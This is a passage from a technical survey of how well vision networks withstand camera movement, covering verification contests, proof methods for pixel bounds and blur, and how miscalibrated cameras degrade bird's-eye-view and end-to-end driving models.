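The certificate depends on the sampled estimates for all 3,500 poses being right at the same time. The simplest way to reach 99% confidence in all of them together is to allow each estimate an error probability of about three in a million.

### Work since 2024

MetaRoom was later used as a task in the 2025 and 2026 verification contests, where programs try to prove the same property without random sampling. Neither paper includes an outdoor equivalent. In 2024, Hu and colleagues listed the lack of real-world validation as a limitation, especially for driving, and attributed it to the absence of a suitable outdoor dataset. A street would be much harder to record than a room with one object on a table, because cars and pedestrians move during scanning.

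Random sampling of camera poses has since been extended from classifiers to robot control. Huang and colleagues, whose statistical limit on a policy's deviation appeared in the previous section, cite both papers as predecessors. They varied all six pose parameters together, within 1° and 1 mm, for a fixed camera filming a simulated arm as it put a bowl in a drawer. Their policy compresses each image into 32 numbers. During training, they penalised the policy according to how much its movements could vary when those numbers changed by the amount a camera displacement typically causes.

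With 200 trial runs, the limit that holds for a new run with 99% probability fell from 0.191 to 0.111 in the policy's own units of movement (medians of three training runs). The limit held in 99 to 100% of the 100 further runs used to check it. The policy needs only one image at a time and no point cloud, and the test covers combined movements, which none of the MetaRoom certificates do. However, the guarantee covers only a randomly drawn pose, whereas a certificate from camera motion smoothing covers every pose within its radius.

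## Proving that a network withstands every movement in a range

A certificate from camera motion smoothing can be wrong in up to 1% of cases, and it applies only to a classifier that averages over many views. Deterministic verification has neither limitation. A verification program takes an ordinary network, a set of allowed images and the required answer, and tries to prove that the network gives that answer for every image in the set. A successful proof has no error rate, but it depends on the program being correct and the set containing every image the camera could take.

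The attempt can end in three ways:

- **Proved:** the calculation rules out a wrong answer for every image in the set.
- **Refuted:** the program finds an image in the set that produces a wrong answer. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it.
- **Undecided:** the program runs out of time or memory, or its approximations are too coarse for either conclusion.

The annual contest between verification programs gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided case. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, so one false proof cancels 15 correct results.

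A program called SobolBox shows why the penalty is so high. It tries many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and, if it finds no violation, can report that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Unlike the smoothing certificates, they have no stated error rate. In a 2025 sentence-classification task, 795 of SobolBox's positive answers counted as correct under the strictest rule for checking counterexamples. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of a millionth, counterexamples contradicted 382 of them.

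### Bounds for one pixel under yaw

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, published a way to prove robustness to changes of perspective. They extended a 2024 method by Batten and others for transformations of flat images. Their version starts from one photograph and the homography for a given camera movement, and treats each pixel separately:

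1. Write the pixel's brightness as a function of the movement.
2. Calculate the brightness at several sample points, and fit straight lines below and above them.
3. Use a limit on how fast the brightness can change to find out how far it might cross a line between the samples, and move the lines outwards by that much.
4. Pass the lines for all pixels to a verification program.

Take a small image 32 pixels wide, from a camera with a focal length of 50 pixels and its principal point in column 16. The pixel in column 20 of the middle row looks 4.57° to the right of centre. If the camera yaws to the right by an angle ψ, the pixel takes its colour from column

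u₀ = 16 + 50 · tan(ψ + 4.57°)

of the original image. That column moves from 20 to 24.4 as the yaw grows from 0 to 5°. Suppose the row is black up to column 21, white in columns 22 and 23, and mid-grey from column 24 onwards. With blending between neighbouring columns, the pixel stays black until 1.14°, turns white by 2.27°, stays white until 3.40° and fades to grey by 4.52°.

Sampling the part from 1° to 2° at its two ends gives brightnesses of 0 and 0.76, so the closest line below the samples joins these two points. But the pixel is still black at 1.14°, where the line has already risen to 0.10, so the line is not a valid lower bound.

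The program doesn't know in advance where the curve bends, so it uses a rate limit, called a Lipschitz constant. The source column moves by at most 0.90 pixels per degree, and the brightness changes by at most 1 from one column to the next, so the brightness changes by at most 0.90 per degree. The line rises by 0.76 per degree. The error J, meaning the height of the line above the curve, therefore changes by at most 1.66 per degree. Between two angles that are h degrees apart, with errors J₁ and J₂, it can't exceed

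(J₁ + J₂)/2 + 1.66 · h/2

For the whole degree, this gives 0.83, far more than the true maximum of 0.10. The program halves the interval and calculates again, dropping any part that can't exceed the largest error found so far by more than a tolerance of 0.01. Around 1.14°, the intervals end up about 0.01° wide. The program then lowers the line by about 0.11, which makes the bound valid at every angle from 1° to 2°, including those it never sampled.

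Without the slope of the line, the calculated rate limit would be 0.90 instead of 1.66, and the search could stop before finding the worst error. An erratum of 23 April 2026 reports that the code had omitted this term and another in the blending of pixels, and that both have been added. Before the correction, a proof could in principle have been wrong. The erratum doesn't mention whether Durand and colleagues recalculated their published results.

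### From pixel bounds to a proof about the network

Independent ranges for each pixel, as in the MetaRoom contest task, allow images that no camera pose could produce, such as ones with ragged edges. Durand and colleagues' lines exclude some of these images because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same yaw angle. Over the range from 0 to 5°, an independent range would allow the example pixel any brightness from 0 to 1 at every angle, while the lines exclude some values, such as white at an angle where the pixel is still black.

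The bounds can't exclude every brightness that a pixel never takes at a given angle. Durand and colleagues use two straight lines below the pixel's brightness curve and two above it. The lower pair can bend only upwards, so it can't follow a pixel that brightens and then darkens again. At 3°, where the example pixel is white (a brightness of 1), the best lower bound is 0.24. The proof must therefore cover every brightness from 0.24 to 1 for this pixel, in every combination with the values the bounds allow its neighbours at the same angle. Larger movements add more bends to the curve, which makes the bounds looser.

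The verification program VENUS then turns the question into a system of inequalities, in which the lines connect the unknown yaw angle to the unknown pixel values. The networks consist mainly of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. If the bounds show that a unit's input always has the same sign, the unit behaves like a linear formula. Otherwise the program has to consider both cases, and the number of combinations can double with every such unit. The proof is complete when no combination allows a wrong label to score at least as high as the correct one.

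VENUS is a complete verifier, so with enough time it always finds a proof or a counterexample. But it searches all the images within the bounds, which include some that the camera cannot produce. A counterexample consists of an angle and a set of pixel values. To refute robustness to camera movement, someone must compute the true image at that angle and confirm that the network gets it wrong. If the network gets it right, its robustness is still undecided.

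The program moves every line outwards by at least the tolerance of 0.01, so the bounds always include noise of up to 0.01 in each pixel, even if the camera hardly moves. That equals about 2.5 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A proof therefore also shows robustness to this noise, and a network that is sensitive to it can't pass, no matter how well it copes with camera movement.

### What the method proved

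Durand and colleagues tested networks from earlier verification contests on 100 images from each of three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the share of images for which they proved that the network's answer stays correct throughout the range.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
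| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Timeouts over all six movements | 0 | 2 | 178 |

For MNIST, the share of images proved robust under yaw fell from 76% for a range of 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Larger networks from the same contests generally did worse, and the share for a six-layer MNIST network was 7% at 5°. For a wider CIFAR-10 network under yaw, 6 of 100 images were proved robust and 50 timed out, so the share that is robust could be from 6% to at least 56%.

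Durand and colleagues attribute the better results for roll and sideways movement to the simplicity of these changes. Under their assumptions, both are affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel and often appear in training data. But vertical movement is also affine in their formula, where it stretches the image, and its results are close to those for forward movement. So simplicity alone doesn't explain the difference. Training may matter more, since networks often train on rotated images but less often on images stretched in one direction.

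The share of cases that can be proved also depends on how the uncovered strip at the image border is filled. For CIFAR-10 and yaw of up to 2.5°, the proof succeeded in 34% of cases with a black strip, and in 42% when the strip was filled by mirroring the image or repeating its edge pixels. At 5° the choice made almost no difference, with 7 to 9% of cases proved.

The angles in the table depend on an assumed focal length, because scanned digits do not come from a camera. Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable and similar effects across the collections. Their reported critical angles correspond to a focal length of about 1.5 times the image width, so a yaw of 5° shifts the picture by about 13% of its width. In the 1,920-pixel-wide driving image from the first section, the same yaw shifts the centre by less than 5%. The lengths in metres depend on the camera's assumed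 height above the flat surface.

### How many traffic sign cases were refuted?

The zeros for traffic signs look like a complete failure of the network, but they show only that there were no proofs. With 100 images and six movements there were 600 cases. If 178 of them timed out, 422 are left, and the paper doesn't report how many of these had a counterexample from a real camera pose. (Its more detailed table, which is meant to mark timeouts in brackets, marks none for traffic signs.)

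For some of the 422 images, VENUS may have found a counterexample that no camera could produce. The network may have misclassified others even before any camera movement, since the contest reports give its accuracy on German signs as 81.5%. The number of refuted cases could therefore be anywhere from zero to 422. Computing each sign's image at a few hundred angles between 0 and 5° and running the network on all of them would narrow this range, because a single wrong answer would refute a case. This would take far less time than the proofs, which took almost 90 minutes on average for the traffic signs.

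Results for pixel noise suggest that the network was unlikely to pass anyway. The contests include 45 noise tests for three traffic sign networks, including the one that Durand and colleagues used, with noise limits from 1 to 15 brightness steps. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 tests, and in 2026 it found them in 36. No program proved any of the tests in either year. Only two tests were left unresolved in 2025, so at least seven of the nine with the smallest noise limit, one step, had a counterexample.

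The camera method's tolerance alone adds noise of about 2.5 steps, so a network this sensitive would have had almost no chance of a proof even with a motionless camera. Durand and colleagues also link the zeros to the known weakness of these networks to pixel noise. They got the same result when they replaced the black border with a mirrored one. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the network, but it shows very little about how the network responds to camera movement.

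### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. Its output would help a pilot decide whether to land or go around, a use they chose for its low criticality, in line with aviation guidance. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to keep the proofs manageable. They labelled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and as showing none if it covered less than one, and they excluded the images in between. On the test set, the classifier was correct on 161 of the 187 images with a runway and 433 of the 469 without one.

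They proved robustness for 16% of the correctly classified images under translations of 10 cm and for 1% under rotations of 1°. They describe this as limited robustness and a sign that the classifier is vulnerable to camera movement in practice.

The figure for translation is surprisingly low for such a small disturbance. If a camera 100 m above the runway moves 10 cm sideways, even the bottom row of a 32-pixel-high image shifts by less than 0.02 pixels. No pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.02 as a result, which is close to the 0.01 tolerance. If the case study used the same tolerance as the other tests, many of the proofs may have failed because the network is sensitive to noise or the bounds were too loose, not because of the movement. Repeating the calculation with a range of zero would show how many proofs fail without any movement.

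A rotation of 1° is a larger change, about half a pixel if the image covers 60°. The 16% and 1% are minimum shares of robust images, so the classifier doesn't necessarily fail on the rest. It might fail on many of them, but the paper reports no counterexamples.

### MetaRoom in the verification contests

A 2023 workshop paper by Hu, Changliu Liu and Ding Zhao studied verification against camera movement along or around one axis. The MetaRoom contest task simplifies that problem by supplying the pixel ranges, so the verification programs need no camera geometry. Its 100 cases use networks with four or six convolutional layers that assign one of 20 labels to a colour image of 32 × 56 pixels. The example radii are 0.00001 m for a forward shift and 0.00025° for yaw. The time limit averages about three and a half minutes per case.

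| Program | 2025: proved | 2025: refuted | 2026: proved | 2026: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 | 93 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 | 92 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 | 93 | 5 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 93 | 6 |
| Bright | – | – | 93 | 6 |
| n2v | – | – | 91 | 5 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 0 | 4 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 0 |

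Agate also submitted four invalid counterexamples in 2026, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck's two developers built it in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall.

PyRAT's perfect score in 2025 depended on how the organisers checked counterexamples. The same image can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers published one set of results with no tolerance for rounding and another with a tolerance of a millionth. PyRAT had 97 proofs and scored 100 for the task in the first set, but in the second, counterexamples contradicted two of those proofs and its score fell to 68.7. For 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that a counterexample that works only with a tolerance still earns points but can't overturn another program's proof.

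Three programs solved 99 of the 100 cases in 2026, so the task is now of little further use for comparing programs. These results are much weaker evidence that networks withstand camera movement, because the movements are so tiny. Even so, the programs refuted up to six cases. Checking whether a real camera pose causes the error in such a case would require computing the images along the movement from the original point cloud.

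### Proofs against motion blur

A homography describes a camera that is still but in a slightly wrong pose. Benedikt Brückner and Alessio Lomuscio presented a separate method for cameras that shake during the exposure at the AAAI conference in 2025. They describe it as the first to verify robustness against specific blur patterns such as camera shake.

Their method changes the strength of the blur gradually. Let x be the sharp image, b the fully blurred one and s the strength, from 0 to 1. The image at strength s is then

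(1 − s) · x + s · b

Each pixel's brightness changes in an exact straight line as the blur strength s increases. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the sharp image and 0.8 in the blurred one, it has 0.5 at half strength. The method therefore doesn't need samples, rate limits or extra tolerance. Brückner and Lomuscio add the formula to the network as a first layer, so s is the only unknown input. Unlike the sets for yaw, the set of images contains no impossible combinations of pixels. If the program can't complete the proof for the whole range of s at once, it divides the range into smaller parts.

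This simplicity makes the blur somewhat less realistic. At half strength, a 9-pixel smear becomes a sharp image with a faint 9-pixel smear over it. A real camera that moved half as far would produce a smear of about 4.5 pixels and no sharp image underneath. A proof for all strengths therefore doesn't automatically cover shorter movements, which need their own blur patterns.

### How the proved ranges compare with real camera movements

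No one has published measurements of how far cameras typically shift or rotate on working vehicles, so an exact comparison isn't possible. As a rough guide, the 0.57° tilt of the loose bracket described earlier is about 2,300 times the contest's example angle, and its 0.5 mm shift is 50 times the example shift.

Splitting a larger range into small pieces and proving each one separately could close this gap for a single axis. Covering yaw from −0.5° to 0.5° in pieces of the contest's size would take 2,000 proofs for every image. At the contest's time limit, that could take almost five days, and one undecided piece would leave part of the range unproven. Covering several axes at once would require a proof for every combination of their pieces.

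Durand and colleagues' ranges start at zero and extend 1 to 5° in one direction. That is wide enough for a loose bracket, but a bracket that can slip either way needs a second proof. Their formulas allow all six movements at once, but every published result covers only one at a time, so none of these guarantees applies to a camera that both pitches and yaws.

Image size is a further obstacle. Calculating the bounds for a CIFAR-10 image took an average of 31 minutes on a laptop. A driving image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has about 2,000 times as many pixels, so at the same speed per pixel, the bounds alone would take about six weeks. The contests have started to include object detectors, but the 2026 YOLO task uses a reduced model with images of 52 × 52 pixels and tests it against pixel noise. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the task's 72 cases. A comparable proof for a full-size driving detector and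 a moving camera would need much faster methods and, if the camera shifts as well as turns, a way to handle scenes that aren't flat.

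## Driving detectors that rely on stored camera positions

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector uses each camera's stored extrinsics (its position and orientation) to match parts of the image to places on the road. If a camera moves and the stored values stay the same, the detector can put objects in the wrong place, even when its network still recognises everything in view. A classifier can't fail this way because it doesn't locate objects.

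### From a map cell to a pixel

BEVFormer, a 2022 detector that several later systems extend, shows how this works. It divides the car's surroundings into a map of 200 × 200 cells and places four 3D points at different heights in each cell. For every point, it goes through the same steps:

1. The stored extrinsics convert the point's position relative to the car into a position relative to the camera.
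2. The intrinsics and a division by depth convert this into a pixel position.
3. The detector reads image features at several spots around that pixel. Training determines how far from the pixel these spots lie.
4. The detector combines the features from all cameras that see the point and adds them to the map cell.

Suppose the example camera from the first section faces forward and turns 1° to the right, while the stored extrinsics still describe a camera facing straight ahead. A car 50 m ahead appears 17.5 pixels to the left of the image centre. The map cell at the middle of the car still projects to the image centre, where the picture shows the car's right edge. The features from the middle of the car go to a cell almost a metre to the left.

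The spots in step 3 do little to prevent this. Pan and colleagues explain that BEVFormer uses them to search locally around the calculated pixel and cannot correct the pixel itself. Other detectors work in the opposite direction, estimating a depth for each pixel and using the extrinsics to place its features on the map. A wrong pose therefore places those features in the wrong cell.

### How an angle error becomes an error in metres

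A yaw error of δ displaces an object at distance z sideways by z · tan δ. A 1° error displaces an object 50 m away by 0.87 m, about half the width of a car. This displacement grows in proportion to distance, whereas a sideways error of 10 cm in the camera's position displaces every object by 10 cm.

Pitch errors can do more damage, because some software calculates distance from the point where an object touches the road. For a camera at height h above flat ground, a road point that appears at an angle β below the horizontal is h/tan β away. With the camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 50 m away appears 1.72° below the horizontal. If the camera has tilted up by 0.5° but the software still uses the stored pitch, it calculates with 2.22° and gets 39 m. If the camera has tilted down by 0.5°, it calculates with 1.22° and gets 71 m.

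| True distance | Sideways error from 1° of yaw | Calculated distance, camera 0.5° too high | Calculated distance, camera 0.5° too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m | 9.4 m | 10.6 m |
| 30 m | 0.52 m | 26 m | 36 m |
| 50 m | 0.87 m | 39 m | 71 m |
| 100 m | 1.75 m | 63 m | 239 m |

The errors are so large because distant road points appear close together just below the horizon. In the example camera's image, only 15 pixels separate the points at 50 m and 100 m, and half a degree of pitch shifts the image by almost 9 pixels. If the camera tilts down by more than 1.72°, the point at 50 m appears above the assumed horizon and the formula gives no distance.

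BEVFormer doesn't assume flat ground, so these distances don't apply to it directly. At 50 m, a pitch error of half a degree moves its reference points up or down by 44 cm, which usually leaves them on the same vehicle. But a network can learn that objects lower in the image are closer, and a pitch error would then distort its distance estimates in a similar way.

### A changed image or outdated extrinsics

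When a camera is knocked, its images change and no longer match the stored extrinsics. Many benchmarks alter only the extrinsics and keep the original images, because this requires no new recordings or rendering. Such tests miss parallax, unfamiliar viewing angles and the gap that may open between neighbouring views when a side camera turns by 15°. They also do not shift the horizon or any visible part of the car's body in the image, as a real movement would. A correction method could use that shift as evidence that the camera has moved.

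Altering the stored extrinsics is a reasonable substitute for rotating the camera by about a degree, because the image shifts but otherwise changes little. It is a poorer substitute for a rotation of 15°.

The opposite case, in which the image changes but the extrinsics are correct, occurs when a manufacturer fits the same software to a different vehicle and calibrates it properly. The tests of end-to-end driving models at the end of this section resemble this case closely.

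### BEVFormer and NCGR under growing errors

In August 2026, Pan and colleagues tested three detectors with altered extrinsics on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a LiDAR. They compared BEVFormer, their extension of it (NCGR), and CAPE, which describes positions relative to each camera and so depends less on the extrinsics.

The main metric is the nuScenes detection score. Half of it is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the detector finds real objects without false detections. A detection matches an object if their centres are within a set distance on the ground (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m). The other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of the matched objects.

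In the hardest version of the main test, all six cameras except the front one had wrong extrinsics. For each moment in the recordings, Pan and colleagues drew new errors of up to 15° around each axis and up to 10 cm along it. BEVFormer's score fell from 51.8% to 28.0%, while NCGR's fell from 52.0% to 39.7%. The table shows the scores for smaller rotations, with the same 10 cm limit on shifts.

| Largest rotation per axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR | BEVFormer's mAP |
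|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 51.8% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 41.7% |
| 3° | 47.2% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 36.8% |
| 6° | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.6% | 28.0% |
| 9° | 34.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 20.5% |
| 12° | 30.2% | 35.6% | 40.9% | 14.9% |
| 15° | 28.0% | 33.2% | 39.7% | 11.3% |

At 15°, BEVFormer kept 54% of its detection score but only 27% of its mAP. The detection score understates the damage because it also gives credit for describing detected objects accurately, even when the detector misses nearly everything else. Some of the objects BEVFormer still found were probably in view of the unaffected front camera.

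An error of 15° is 30 times the half degree that papers commonly cite as drift. Even the wider range only goes up to 2°, so the table's smallest error, 3°, is the most relevant to a camera that is still on its bracket. At 3°, BEVFormer lost 4.6 points, NCGR scored only 1.8 points higher than BEVFormer, and CAPE did better than both. When only the front camera had errors of up to 3°, BEVFormer lost less than two points.

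Pan and colleagues also tested fixed errors, which represent a slipped bracket better than errors that change from moment to moment do. They set the error on every axis to its maximum and randomized only the sign, so the fixed errors were larger on average than the changing ones. With 3° per axis in five cameras, BEVFormer's score fell to 41.8%. Its average position error for matched objects was 0.99 m, compared with 0.78 m under changing errors of up to 3°. Its speed estimates suffered less from the fixed errors, with an average error of 0.42 m/s, compared with 0.46 m/s under the changing errors and 0.39 m/s with correct extrinsics. When a detector compares an object's positions over time, a constant displacement largely cancels out, while a changing one looks like motion.

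With fixed errors of 15° per axis, a combined rotation of roughly 26°, BEVFormer's mAP was only 3.1%, but its detection score was still 24.1%.

### How NCGR shifts the sampling points

NCGR leaves the stored extrinsics as they are and moves the pixel positions calculated from them. In each of BEVFormer's six layers, it adds the following steps between the projection and the reading of features:

1. A small network looks at the features of one camera's image and produces a number between 0 and 1, called the gate. It should be near 0 for a correct camera and near 1 for a badly misaligned one.
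2. A second small network takes the current content of a map cell together with the gate values, and calculates a shift in the image for each camera. The shift can be at most 10% of the image's width and 10% of its height.
3. NCGR multiplies the shift by the gate and adds it to the projected positions of all four points in the cell.

During training, the detector processes the same images twice, once with correct extrinsics and no shifts, and once with wrong extrinsics and the shifts on. The training objective favours a second map that resembles the first. In use, NCGR needs no information about which cameras have moved, and it adds about 6% to the computing time per frame.

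In this experiment, the gate's network can't identify which cameras have an error, because it takes only the image as input and the images are identical whether the extrinsics are right or wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the training data shape the gate's setting, and they leave the spatial adjustment to the second network. Another of their tests suggests that the gate stays partly open even when the extrinsics are correct. Doubling the maximum shift after training would have had no effect with a closed gate, but it lowered the score with correct extrinsics from 52.0% to 36.6%.

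The second network has better evidence, because each map cell collects features from several cameras, and those from a misaligned camera will not match the others. This may be why only the last of the six layers clearly moved the points in the right direction. Over 600 frames with errors of up to 15°, the shifts from that layer reduced the average distance to the correct pixel by 4.3%, from 254.6 to 243.8 pixels. A full correction was impossible anyway, because the shifts are limited to 160 pixels sideways and 93 vertically in images of 1,600 × 928 pixels.

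Even so, when Pan and colleagues switched off the shifts in the trained model, its score in the five-camera test fell from 39.7% to 34.3%. That is still 6.3 points above BEVFormer, so more than half of NCGR's advantage remains without the shifts. This is probably because NCGR was trained on random errors from exactly the range used in the test, while BEVFormer and CAPE ran in their standard configurations. A BEVFormer trained on the same errors would be a fairer comparison, and it could show that much of the benefit is available without any new components.

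### Cameras combined with LiDAR

Adding LiDAR, which measures distance directly, only partly protects a detector from a misaligned camera, because the system still has to match the camera's features with the LiDAR's. Narayanan and colleagues measured the effect of misalignment on nuScenes at angles much closer to plausible drift. Their MambaFusion system includes an alignment module, which compares the camera and LiDAR maps and learns offsets to align them. The table gives the detection scores of an intermediate version of the system with and without this module.

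| Error in the camera poses | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| 0.5° and 5 cm | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| 1° and 10 cm | 67.9% | 71.6% |

Without the alignment module, a calibration error of half a degree lowered the detector's score by 2.4 points, and an error of one degree lowered it by 5.3. With the module, the losses were 1.4 and 3.2 points. The module also adds 1.6 points when the calibration is perfect, so its total benefit under calibration error is larger than the reduction in these losses.

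At 2°, the version with alignment was 6.5 points ahead, and Narayanan and colleagues state that the alignment module cut the loss by 52%. These figures imply that the version without it lost about 9.4 points, or 13% of its score. The complete MambaFusion system lost 12% when all its cameras were switched off. The comparison is rough because the two losses come from different versions and the complete system was trained with missing sensors. Still, it suggests that at around 2°, badly aligned cameras can be about as harmful to such a system as no cameras at all.

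### Why roadside cameras depend mostly on rotation

Some cities mount cameras on poles at junctions and send the positions of detected vehicles to automated cars. Wind, heat and passing lorries can move these cameras too. In *MamV2XCalib*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2025) argue that rotation is the main concern, because roadside cameras typically hang from hinges that let them turn but not move far. They consider shifts of a few centimetres negligible.

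The geometry supports this for distant vehicles, which shift much less in the image when a camera moves by centimetres than when it turns by a degree. Mounting the camera high on a pole also reduces distance errors. If a camera is 6 m above flat ground, a 10 cm error in its height changes a calculated distance of 50 m by about 0.8 m, compared with more than 3 m for a car camera at 1.5 m. A pitch error of half a degree turns 50 m into 47 m or 54 m for the pole camera, compared with 39 m or 71 m for the car camera. The pole camera's error is much smaller, but still enough to put a car in the wrong place.

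Zhu and colleagues use this simplification to recalibrate roadside cameras without closing the road. Their method compares a camera's images with the LiDAR points from a passing vehicle and estimates only the rotation. It reduced random starting errors of up to 20° to an average of 0.63° on one dataset, and errors of up to 5° to an average of 0.27° on another. An error of 0.63° would still shift the estimated position of a vehicle 50 m away by up to 55 cm, so the method can correct most of a large rotation error but may not restore the original accuracy.

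Du, He and Lu (2026) instead correct the error inside the detector in *RECO*. They observe that translation causes most of the error close to the camera and rotation causes most of it far away, so their network estimates one six-number correction for the near part of the scene and another for the far part. The network also sets the boundary between the two parts and blends the corrections around it.

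Du and colleagues trained the detectors with random yaw errors that averaged zero, then tested them with a lasting offset added. The table shows average precision for cars in the easiest category of DAIR-V2X-I, a set of images from roadside cameras in China. BEVHeight is the uncorrected detector.

| Lasting yaw offset | −2° | −1° | 0° | 1° | 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVHeight | 18.0% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 51.4% | 10.3% |
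| One correction for the whole scene | 32.3% | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.0% |
| RECO, near and far corrections | 49.3% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.4% |

BEVHeight's steep losses at 2° are partly due to the strict test, which requires a detected car to overlap the true one by at least 50%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. For a car 1.8 m wide that faces the camera, a detection fails if it is off sideways by more than 0.6 m. A yaw of 2° causes an error of about 0.6 m at 17 m, and a yaw of 1° does so at 34 m. On nuScenes, an error of 0.6 m would fail only the strictest of the four distance limits.

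Two corrections worked better than one, even though a camera has only one pose and a single accurate correction would fix near and far objects alike. Du and colleagues attribute this to the training data, whose errors are spread unevenly over distance, which makes a good overall correction hard to learn. The single correction gave almost the same poor result at every yaw offset, including zero, so the network seems to have lost half its accuracy in becoming insensitive to yaw. RECO's gain therefore shows that two corrections are easier to train, but it provides little evidence about the geometry of moving cameras.

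Du and colleagues found that a lasting height offset of 1 reduced BEVHeight's precision from 48.3% to about 16%, which appears to contradict Zhu and colleagues' findings. Du and colleagues don't state the unit. If it is metres, the offset is ten times the shift in the example above, and no pole camera would move that far without visible damage. The paper also gives two results for BEVHeight under what appears to be the same random height error, 58.6% in one table and 48.3% in another, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

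### Searching for the worst image shift

*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (AAAI 2025) scales and shifts camera images but leaves the stored extrinsics unchanged, so the two no longer match. On five frames, its directed search found more damaging image shifts than random draws did. For the example camera, the largest sideways shift, 10% of the image's width, corresponds to a yaw of about 11°, far beyond ordinary drift.

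The paper also compares ten detectors on a small part of nuScenes. Under the worst scaling and shifting it found, mAP fell from 31.9% to 13.1% for the basic BEVFormer without information from earlier frames, from 35.9% to 12.7% for ORA3D, and from 30.0% to zero for BEVDet. BEVDet's mAP also fell to zero under changed colours and under motion blur, so its failure isn't specific to geometry.

PolarFormer, which describes the surroundings by angle and distance from the car, was the most robust detector in the smaller test. In a larger test on the full validation set, the search optimised the shifts on two frames per scene and kept each result fixed for about ten seconds, much like cameras that have slipped and stayed there. This reduced PolarFormer's mAP from 50.0% to 1.4%. Random scaling and shifting reduced it only to 42.9%, even with the worst of five attempts used for each frame.

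A small BEVFormer that also uses earlier frames did better, falling from 37.0% to 18.1%. Earlier frames may help a detector through a disturbance, but the search did not use them when choosing the shifts, so it may not have found the worst case for that model. The large difference between random and optimised shifts for PolarFormer suggests that testing only random errors can understate the possible harm. A bracket that slips in an unlucky direction could do far more harm than the average suggests, although nobody has shown that shifts this damaging exist within a degree or two.

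### End-to-end driving models with moved cameras

An end-to-end driving model goes from camera images to a planned path in one network, so a camera error can affect the path without first appearing as a misplaced object. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto et al., 2026) compares several models on a viewpoint-change benchmark introduced with VR-Drive, a 2025 system. The benchmark re-renders nuScenes scenes from cameras tilted by 5° or 10°, raised by 1 m, lowered by 0.7 m, or moved forward by 1 m. The models receive the new extrinsics, so the changes imitate a different vehicle with its own calibration, and they are much larger than drift.

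The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Model | Original cameras | Pitch −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
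| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' model | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |

VR-Drive was the most stable overall, probably because its training included images rendered from random camera poses. Its collision rate, the share of planned paths that would hit something, was 0.06% with the cameras in their original positions and at most 0.14% when they were moved. World4Drive's rate rose from 0.26% to 6.40% when the cameras were moved forward.

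To achieve similar stability without extra training views, Hashimoto and colleagues extended World4Drive with a large pretrained network that estimates depth and 3D structure from images. This helped greatly when the cameras moved up or down, but hardly at all when they moved forward.

To find out why, they repeated the forward test with images from the moved cameras, but gave the part of the model that assigns a 3D position to each pixel the old extrinsics from training. The path error dropped from 6.61 m to 0.51 m, almost the original value. Using the old extrinsics for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 m. The correct extrinsics had caused the failure because the model had been trained on only one camera arrangement and could not handle the unfamiliar 3D positions they produced.

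Recalibrating a moved camera would therefore have made this model's planned path worse. Accurate recalibration protects a network only if its training covered the new pose. The result comes from one model and a one-metre shift, so it doesn't show that outdated extrinsics are safe. Keeping the old values after moving all the cameras forward by a metre also misplaces every object by about a metre, and the path error might not reveal this.

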